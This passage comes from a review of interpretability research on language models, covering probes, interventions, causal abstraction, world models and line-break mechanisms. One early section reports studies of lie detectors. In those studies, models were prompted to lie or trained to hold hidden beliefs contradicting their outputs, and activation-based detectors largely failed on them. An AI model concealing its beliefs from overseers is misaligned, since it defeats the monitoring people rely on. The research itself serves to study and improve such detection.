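A probe that ignored "not", but was otherwise as accurate as before, would have scored about 18% on the negated facts at layer 56. The actual score of 37.3% lies between that and guessing, so the probes were neither tracking truth nor just ignoring "not". Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements. One candidate could be whether a statement is widely believed.

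On Yetman's account, a state can carry information about something through an indirect correlation, however that correlation arises. For example, if a state tracks whether a statement is widely believed, and most widely believed statements are true, the state carries information about truth.

This is correct, but the amount of information depends on the inputs. Suppose a state indicates whether the unnegated version of a statement is true, and is right 82% of the time. On a balanced set of unnegated statements, it carries about 0.32 bits about truth. If the experimenter negates a random half of them, the state matches the statement's truth 82% of the time on the unnegated half and 18% on the negated half, and its information about truth drops to zero. A later layer could still combine the state with the presence of "not" to compute whether the whole sentence is true, but then the state would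 represent the truth of the unnegated claim. Information alone isn't enough to determine whether the state represents that or the truth of the whole sentence, which is why Yetman adds further conditions.

The failure also doesn't show that LLaMA's activations lack information about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only three late layers, and simple probes often do best on a network's middle layers. *Truth is Universal*, which cites their result, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

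In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found new conditions under which such probes fail. They tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes did badly, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The researchers recommend training probes on data in which truth isn't correlated with other properties that a probe could pick up.

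Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these 13 models. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney notes that it had an advantage because the study chose beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

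### Interventions that open an unused path

Interventions should help identify states that merely correlate with a structure, because changing a state the model doesn't use shouldn't change its output. This test works only if the intervention changes nothing else.

Let $Z$ be $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one. An activation consists of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first always equals $Z$, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but on every real input it is 0. Another part of the network, which the experimenter leaves alone, also tracks the subject's number. The network chooses "are" when this score is positive and "is" when it is negative:

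$$\text{score} = h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}Z$$

The network always chooses the right verb, and the activation $(h_1, h_2)$ plays no part in it.

Now suppose that an experimenter studies the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The component of the activation along $v$ is $Z/\sqrt{2}$, so a probe that reads only this component is always right. The experimenter then takes the activation for a singular subject, $(-1, 0)$, and replaces its component along $v$ with the one from a plural subject, $(1, 0)$:

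$$h' = (-1, 0) + \big[(2, 0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The score rises from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, and the network switches from "is" to "are". The reverse swap works too. The probe and the swap both succeed, but for unrelated reasons. The probe works because of $h_1$, which has no effect on the verb, and the swap works because it pushes $h_2$ to a value it never normally has.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (2024). They reported it in a language model identifying who receives something in a sentence, and in one recalling facts. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction that changes the output most, because that search favors mixtures such as $v$.

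Ablation can mislead in the same way. Deleting the component along $v$ turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which gives a score of zero and makes "is" and "are" equally likely. Under Harding's test for Use, this would count as evidence that the model was using the information. Her control condition wouldn't help, because $h_2$ never varies on real inputs, so nobody could train a probe to monitor it. The experimenter could instead edit $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately. Setting $h_1$ to zero removes all the information about grammatical number from the activation and leaves the verb unchanged. Comparing edited activations with real ones would also help, since no real input gives $h_2$ a value of 1.

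Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the original definition, and that the cases found in real models came from the way the directions were trained and evaluated. Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the original paper.

The reply is right that an unused component doesn't discredit a direction. Suppose that $h_2$ also equals $Z$. A swap along $v$ now turns $(-1, -1)$ into $(1, 1)$. The direction still includes $h_1$, which no later layer reads, but the swap works through $h_2$, which now carries information about the subject. The experimenter can distinguish this case from the original example by swapping only $h_2$, which has the full effect here but does nothing in the original.

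### Maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers also use interventions to test claims about whole algorithms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task from psychology in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. For "A A, B C" the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. One algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results, but a network might get the right answers another way.

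Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether the network implements the algorithm. It requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that an intervention on the network has the same result as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching intervention. "Run" gives the resulting values, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

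Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. In the "A A, B C" example, the other input could be "A D, E E". Taking the algorithm's result for the second pair from that input changes it to "match", so the final answer should change from no to yes. The experimenter makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether its answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

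The algorithm's variable need not correspond to a single neuron. In a network that Geiger and colleagues describe, two neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ for the first pair of objects. Both are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so the variable corresponds to whether the two neurons have equal values.

That network was built by hand. In a trained network, an earlier study by Geiger and others found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they did find a match after rotating the space of activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a reversible map $\phi$. It converts both activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and converts the result back:

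$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

Gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ until the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's. The original method allowed only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the standard becomes trivial without a limit on how complicated the map between activations and the algorithm's variables can be. If a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the task in steps that fit into the network's layers, there is a map under which the network implements that algorithm. The proof assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that some activation at each layer could produce each possible output. Roughly, because the activation still identifies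 the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can pair each swap with an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used Pythia models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. With linear maps, alignment accuracy rose during training, at roughly the same pace as the model's performance.

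Testing on new sentences didn't expose the problem when they used the same names as the training set, but accuracy was low when the names were different. Restricting the maps to linear ones isn't a complete safeguard either, because linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that they too had learned part of it. Sutter and colleagues say their results make them favor linear maps, but that they can't justify this preference formally.

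Geiger and colleagues reply that the theorem is no reason to reject causal abstraction as an account of what implementing an algorithm means, because even a contrived map lets an experimenter control the network and predict what it would do under each intervention. In their view, the theorem shows that a network can implement an algorithm without the algorithm explaining much. They point out that the maps were strikingly hard to find, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the pairs task. For the other two, nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer.

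Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child who can do the pairs task with shapes and faces is using the general algorithm, they should also succeed with arrows. If they fail, whatever internal state they were using represented sameness only within a limited domain. A contrived map doesn't support this kind of prediction, because it depends on details of the inputs used to build it. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

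This gives researchers a reason to prefer simple maps without assuming how networks store information. The drawback is that whether an algorithm explains a network now depends on which new inputs a researcher wants to predict. Whether a network misrepresents something also depends on this choice. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and by its standard the network has made no error. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can say the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

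### Safeguards

Interventions need random-network baselines as much as probes do. An experimenter who trains a map to make swaps succeed should also train one on a network with random weights. If swaps succeed in both networks, the map may be performing the task instead of the network.

Testing a probe or intervention requires inputs in which the structure being studied no longer correlates with other features that could explain the result. A random split of the data preserves those correlations. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes passed a test on new topics but failed on sentences containing "not". The nonlinear maps passed a test on new sentences but failed on new names.

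Restricting probes and maps to linear ones makes it harder for them to solve the task themselves, but they may then miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks can store a sequence of symbols this way, with the direction of an activation encoding the symbol and its size encoding the position. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both stores nonlinearly and uses. Linear probes and maps are therefore a reasonable default, but failing to find information with them is weak evidence that it is absent, as the black and white labels in Othello showed.

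Getting the same result from several methods is stronger evidence only if the methods would fail for different reasons. In the example with two numbers, the probe, the swap and the ablation all used the same direction, and all three were misleading. Tracing which components write to a state and which read from it would have revealed the problem, because no component reads $h_1$. The Gemma study of agreement provides this kind of evidence.

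The evidence from the Othello edits is also fairly strong. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes trained to predict the board and never adjusted them to produce particular moves, so a search for whatever changes the output can't explain why the edits worked.

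## Evidence from models trained on natural language and code

The Othello result comes from a small network trained only on lists of moves. Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote for many purposes, and no set of rules specifies the hidden state behind it. Researchers have nevertheless found information in these models about colours, places, dates, the contents of containers and the lengths of lines. Most of this work provides much better evidence for Information than for Use. The main exception is a 2025 study of how a model breaks lines of text.

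### Colours and directions

Some early work looked only at behaviour. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2 with prompts. In the colour test that Yetman cites, GPT-3 scored 34% with the real pairs of colour codes and names, 36% with rotated pairs and 13% with scrambled pairs. The largest GPT-2 scored 19%, 18% and 16%, so preserving the relations among the colours hardly improved its score.

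A simple rule could explain some of GPT-3's correct answers. The prompt included the primary colours, and Patel and Pavlick accepted any part of a colour's full name, such as "blue" for "navy blue". A model that always gave the name of the nearest colour code in the prompt would therefore get some shades right. It would do equally well after a rotation, which preserves the distances between codes.

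That rule helps less in their test of compass directions. The prompt labelled positions in a grid with some of the eight directions, such as north and east, and the models had to label others, such as south and west. GPT-3's first answer was right 30% of the time in unaltered grids, 29% in rotated grids and 8% in scrambled ones. Guessing among the eight directions would be right 13% of the time. A model that treats "south" as the opposite of "north" can also succeed in a rotated grid.

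GPT-3's answers suggest that something inside the model preserves the relations among the words, but they don't identify an internal state that we could test against Harding's criteria. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared models' internal activations for single-word colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space whose distances reflect how different two colours look to people, and found that the two arrangements align. This is evidence of Information about which colours resemble each other.

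### What is in the beaker

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of states that, unlike colours, change as a text goes on. They used BART and T5, two older models in which an encoder turns the input into activations and a decoder writes the output from them. (The first author is Belinda Li, not the Kenneth Li who led the Othello study.)

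One of their datasets, Alchemy, describes beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists the initial contents of every beaker, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The text never states what the beakers contain after an instruction. The researchers fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe on the activations where a beaker is first described. BART's and T5's encoders read in both directions, so these activations can reflect what happens to the beaker later.

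With T5, the probe gave the exact final contents of 75.5% of beakers. But many beakers never change, so repeating the initial contents scores 62.7%. A probe on a network with random weights scored 64.9%. By Garg's measure, T5 closed only about 30% of the gap between the random-network score and perfect accuracy. Results were better on TextWorld, a text adventure with chests, keys and doors. There the probe got all the facts right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for always giving the most common state. It therefore closed about 83% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. The probe recovered a complete situation much less often, 14.3% of the time in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld.

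Li, Nye and Andreas tested Use with two texts that began with the same beakers but drained different ones. They took the encoder's activations for the beaker drained only in the second text and pasted them into the first text's activations. The result corresponds to a situation that neither text describes, in which both beakers are empty. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions that the decoder then wrote were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. With BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

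The swap also bears on Misrepresentation. Although the first text never emptied the second beaker, the decoder mostly avoided instructions that needed liquid from it. But the pasted activations came from a text in which the beaker was empty and an instruction had just mentioned draining it. A decoder that avoided all recently drained beakers, even those with liquid left, would give much the same result. Pasting in activations from a text that drained only half the beaker would separate these explanations. Li, Nye and Andreas also leave open whether the models' ordinary mistakes come from errors in the represented state.

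### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's Llama-2 models, which have between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, represent where real places are. They ran the names of places through each model, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted when a historical figure died, when a song, film or book came out, or when a newspaper printed a headline. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones.

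A probe could score well here even if the model had no map. Suppose the activations indicated only which country a place was in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could then give each direction the coordinates of that country's center, and all the information about where countries are would be in the probe's weights.

To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on places in that country. They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. Their error measure is the share of other items whose predicted positions lie closer to the right answer than the item's own prediction does, so guessing gives 0.5. The results for the largest model were:

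| Data | $R^2$ | Error, ordinary test | Block left out | Error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.071 | Country | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.121 | State | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.262 | Borough | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | Century | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | Decade | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | Year | 0.200 |

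Leaving out a century barely affected the probes for historical figures, whereas leaving out a country more than doubled the error, to a value still well below 0.5. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, because it could instead have a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

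They tested Use on only a few individual neurons, whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. In the smallest model, they held one "time neuron" at a range of values while the model completed a sentence about when a song, a film or a book was written. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. They also set two time neurons and two space neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the predictions that worsened most. For one space neuron, these included "Europe" after phrases like "one of the oldest cities in". For the time neurons, most were words in the titles of songs and albums, not dates. These neurons may help the model recall works from a particular period, or they may carry other information as well.

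Gurnee and Tegmark call these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. That seems too strong for three sentences and four neurons. None of the tests moved a city on the decoded map to see whether the model's answers about its neighbours changed to match, as the Othello edits did with discs. Later work may not fill this gap. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports further evidence of times and places, but its method needs only the models' output embeddings, so it bears only on Information.

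### The same geometry from word counts

Gurnee and Tegmark present their map as evidence that models learn more than superficial statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that very simple statistics can produce the same kind of geometry.

They worked mainly with word embedding models, which learn one list of numbers for each word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. These models have no attention heads and don't process sentences. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their separate probabilities. Training depends on a table whose entries are approximately

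$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than they would by chance. The embeddings encode the strongest patterns in this table, which are its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

Suppose that in an invented language the entry for two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year. It is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. With the seasons in the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table is

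$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two strongest patterns are $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, both with an eigenvalue of 1.4. Scaling them by the theory's formula and using them as coordinates puts spring at $(0.84, 0)$, summer at $(0, 0.84)$, autumn at $(-0.84, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -0.84)$. The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the model's only input was the counts. The next pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape.

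Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that if co-occurrence depends only on the distance between words along some underlying scale, the patterns in it are waves along that scale, and the slowest waves are the strongest. Months therefore form a circle and years form an open curve, with faster waves adding ripples. For places, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can combine them to reconstruct latitude and longitude. The predictions matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

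Accurate linear probes are therefore not evidence that a model has learned more than word co-occurrence. Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier studies of word embeddings covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, so large models may well contain more geographic information than word counts provide. To measure how much more, an experimenter could train the same probes on word embeddings learned from the same text and use their accuracy as a baseline, as Garg does for Othello.

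But the co-occurrences have a cause. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August" because people ski in winter. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" because it is ambiguous.) A handful of seasonal words from elsewhere in the vocabulary was enough to recover the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, didn't work. The researchers explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that makes some words more likely and others less. This account of how the information gets into the model supports the idea behind the compression argument, that variables which shape a text can leave their structure in a model trained on it.

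It also leaves open whether models use the geometry (Use). Word embeddings on their own have no downstream system to use it, but a language model has many layers that could. Karkada and colleagues think models do use it, and cite studies of sums such as "five months after November". Researchers have barely begun to test this for latitude and longitude.

The theory also covers only fixed associations between words. Counting pairs of words can't reveal whether the second beaker is empty, since that depends on the order of the instructions. The theory doesn't explain how context changes an activation either. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the activations for the months become more circular from layer to layer, and Karkada and colleagues say this still needs an explanation.

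### Programs and permutations

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. They generated the 500,000 training programs at random, so this is a controlled setting like Othello rather than human-written code. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the world before and after it ran, but the training text never showed the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote turned all the given starting grids into the correct final ones.

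As the model wrote a program, its activations were probed for the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined scores were 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3 for one with two. But a flexible probe might compute the robot's states itself by running the program, using activations that contained only the starting grids and a list of operations.

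To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the operations new meanings. For example, the token for "turn right" might move the robot forward. They worked out the new states for the same programs and trained new probes to predict them from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of the operations, the new probes should do as well as the old ones. Instead, the score of the probe with one hidden layer fell from 79.1 to 66.7. Under a milder change that only swapped left and right, it fell to 76.7.

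The larger drop is hard to interpret by itself. Under the new meanings, four of the five operations turn the robot instead of two, so the robot's direction may be harder to work out from any list. Exchanging left and right avoids this problem, but it lowered the scores for the current state by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, possibly because the new path is often a mirror image of the old one, which a probe can easily compute. A fixed difference in difficulty wouldn't explain why most of the gaps grew as the model got better at writing correct programs.

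Jin and Rinard also claim that the activations encode states the program hasn't reached yet, which they suggest is a form of intent. The evidence for this is weaker. Their best probe scored 77.3 for the state two operations ahead, compared with 75.6 for assuming that nothing would change. For one operation ahead, it scored 79.2, below the 83.9 for the same assumption. Although they call their control an intervention, it changes the labels that the probe learns, not the model's activations, so the study tests Information and not Use.

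Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how models compute the state that results from a series of changes. They trained language models, some of them pretrained, to give the order of a set of objects after a sequence of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms.

The first mechanism resembles an associative scan. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine neighbouring swaps in one layer and combine the results in the next. This way it can compute the overall effect of eight swaps in three rounds instead of eight. In the second mechanism, the network first computes whether the number of swaps is even or odd. This rules out three of the six possible orders of three objects, and a scan then narrows down the remaining three.

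Neither mechanism applies the swaps one at a time, as a person moving the objects would, so a model can reach the right state without computing each state from the one before. These results are more direct evidence about Use than probe results are, because they describe how the network computes its answer.

However, the models had been trained specifically on this task. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) made the task closer to ordinary code, with programs that rearrange variables and sometimes print their values. Transformers trained to predict the next token failed, while some recurrent networks did well. A transformer that can learn a method of tracking state from suitable training won't necessarily learn it from text.

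### How a model breaks a line

Many documents in a model's training data, including emails, source code and court rulings, have a maximum line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in these documents. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.

In one prompt, each line has room for 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 9 characters with the space before it. The line already has 42, which leaves room for only 8, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model receives only tokens, and it isn't told how many characters each one contains or how long a line can be.

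The model first estimates the number of characters in the current line. In the first layer, several attention heads respond to how far back the last line break is. Early in a line, such a head attends to the line break, and later it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output approximates the character count as the number of tokens times their average length, about four characters, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different parts of the line, and adding their outputs gives a better estimate than any single head. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

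The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart unless the line were very long. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model does not store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe can recover it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Their first probes also targeted the wrong quantities, and they made little progress until they identified the model's variables by other means.

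Next, the model compares the count with the line width. A partly separate set of heads measures the lengths of earlier lines, and the activations at the line breaks carry the result. "Boundary heads" then match the current count against this width. How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on a product of two lists of numbers, one from each position. Suppose, to simplify, that the curve is part of a circle, with the count $i$ at angle $\theta i$ and the width $k$ at angle $\theta k$. If the head's weights rotate the count by a further $\theta\varepsilon$, the product is

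$$\cos\big(\theta(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

A boundary head with offset $\varepsilon$ responds most strongly when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. In the example, $k = 50$ and $i = 42$, so the strongest response would come from a head with $\varepsilon = 8$. If the counts lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply $i$ by $k$, and the product would keep rising instead of peaking near the edge of the page. Claude has several boundary heads with different offsets. One of them responds similarly when 5 and 17 characters remain, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the two cases.

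The last step is determining whether the next word fits on the line. About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary separates line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

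Gurnee and colleagues tested Use by deleting the part of an early activation that contains the count. This had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. Harding asks for this kind of specificity in her control condition, though a change in some other property could still go unnoticed if it affected only line breaks. They also changed the count to a chosen value $c$, by subtracting the average activation for the original count and adding the average for the new one:

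$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this change in three early layers at the last two tokens, adjusting the earlier token's count to match. This altered whether the model broke the line, and editing only the six dimensions was enough. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also worked.

In Harding's terms, this is close to a modify intervention, and it shows that the activation could misrepresent the count. The number of tokens in a line correlates with the number of characters, and the average activation for 42 characters would reflect both, so the swap alone can't show which one the activation represents. But the counting heads correct for the length of each token, which would serve no purpose if the model were only counting tokens.

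Gurnee and colleagues also found an input that seems to make the model miscount without editing its activations. In records of code changes, the characters "@@" can mark where to start counting. Inserting them into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@". The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and the line break remained the top prediction for most of them. The few that disrupted the prediction most were mainly associated with code. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to have a larger effect.

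Changed attention makes a wrong count likely. To establish Misrepresentation, an experimenter would also have to show that the activations indicate the wrong number after "@@", and that restoring the right number brings back the line break. The experimenter could use the edit with $\mu_c$ to restore the right number.

The curve may also matter less on some inputs than on others. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a later experiment on a helix in a model's fifth layer that carries the character count. Deleting the helix had little effect on line breaks at normal widths, but errors increased as the lines got wider. Other parts of the activation may carry a second copy of the count, or the model may use a cruder rule at familiar widths.

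## World models and collections of heuristics

Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who is driving her usual route home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is now. If she arrives home with the children, she may have found the school using a map, on her phone or in her head. Or she may have tried possible routes one by one until one led there. Or she may have turned right at every opportunity, if the local streets happen to make that rule work from any starting point.

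All three methods get the children home, so we can't tell from the outcome whether Maha has a map. Failure wouldn't show that she lacks one, because she could have a perfect map and find every road to the school blocked. She could also turn right every time out of habit, because she finds right turns more comfortable, without representing the rule.

Language models raise the same problem. A world model consists of internal states that track the changing state of the process behind a sequence. A heuristic gives right answers over a limited range of inputs without tracking the full state that determines those answers. A model can represent some variables, such as its current position on a route, without having a world model, just as Maha could know exactly which street she is on and still rely on a heuristic to get to the school.

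Yetman concludes that researchers have to look inside a model to find out which method it uses. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside isn't enough. They are mainly concerned with beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Belief and acceptance can both guide what she says, so an observer has to vary the evidence and the practical stakes to tell them apart. Beliefs should respond to evidence, while acceptance also depends on the stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make such fine distinctions.

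They borrow an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

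Friedman and Duede think that other methods matter more than internal ones. Their argument concerns mental states, so it doesn't apply directly to an activation that represents the number of a noun. The lesson of the fish still applies, because researchers need to observe varied behaviour to know which alternatives to test for inside a model. Watching Maha make one trip doesn't show which method she uses, but closing a street might. With a map she could find another way, whereas turning right every time might no longer lead to the school.

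### Two routes to the same place

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as street maps and board games. Researchers usually check whether a model's next token is legal. A model that allowed exactly the legal tokens in every situation would have recovered the rules, but a model can come close to this without tracking the state of the world.

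Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the game so far and gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

Longer continuations expose the problem. Suppose each column can hold six discs, and column 1 contains two discs on one board and three on another. Up to three consecutive moves in column 1 are legal on both boards, but a fourth is legal only on the first. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, guarantees that any two states have some continuation that is legal from only one of them, as long as states with the same legal continuations count as one. Vafa and colleagues call the set of the shortest such continuations the boundary between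 the two states.

They turn this into two requirements:

- Compression: histories that reach the same state should allow the same continuations.
- Distinction: histories that reach different states should differ in the continuations they allow, and in the right way.

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be histories that reach the states $q_1$ and $q_2$. $L(q)$ is the set of continuations that are legal from $q$, and $L_m(s)$ is the set that the model accepts after $s$, which in the main tests means that every token has a probability above 1%. $B$ is the true boundary, and $B_m$ is the boundary implied by the model. Distinction then has two scores:

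$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of continuations separating the two states that also separate the histories for the model. Precision is the share of continuations separating the histories for the model that also separate the states. The Connect Four model that ignores the board has a recall of zero. In the compression test, the true boundary is empty, so a pair of histories scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

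Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to taxi routes in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third on random walks. For new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of the routes the models produced were valid. The first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

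| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time, so the activations carry a lot of information about location. Yet the model trained on shortest routes failed nine out of ten compression tests, accepting different continuations after two histories with the same current intersection and destination.

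However, the compression test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations of one history and gave a score of 0 if the model assigned any token in them a probability of 1% or less after the other history. If each continuation had 50 turns, a model with a 1 in 2,200 chance of such a disagreement at each turn would fail half the tests. The score of 0.50 for random walks is therefore compatible with a fairly accurate map.

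Other results are harder to attribute to the scoring. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes, adding an imaginary street only when a route couldn't otherwise continue. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran east but were labeled "northwest", and streets that would have to pass over others. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

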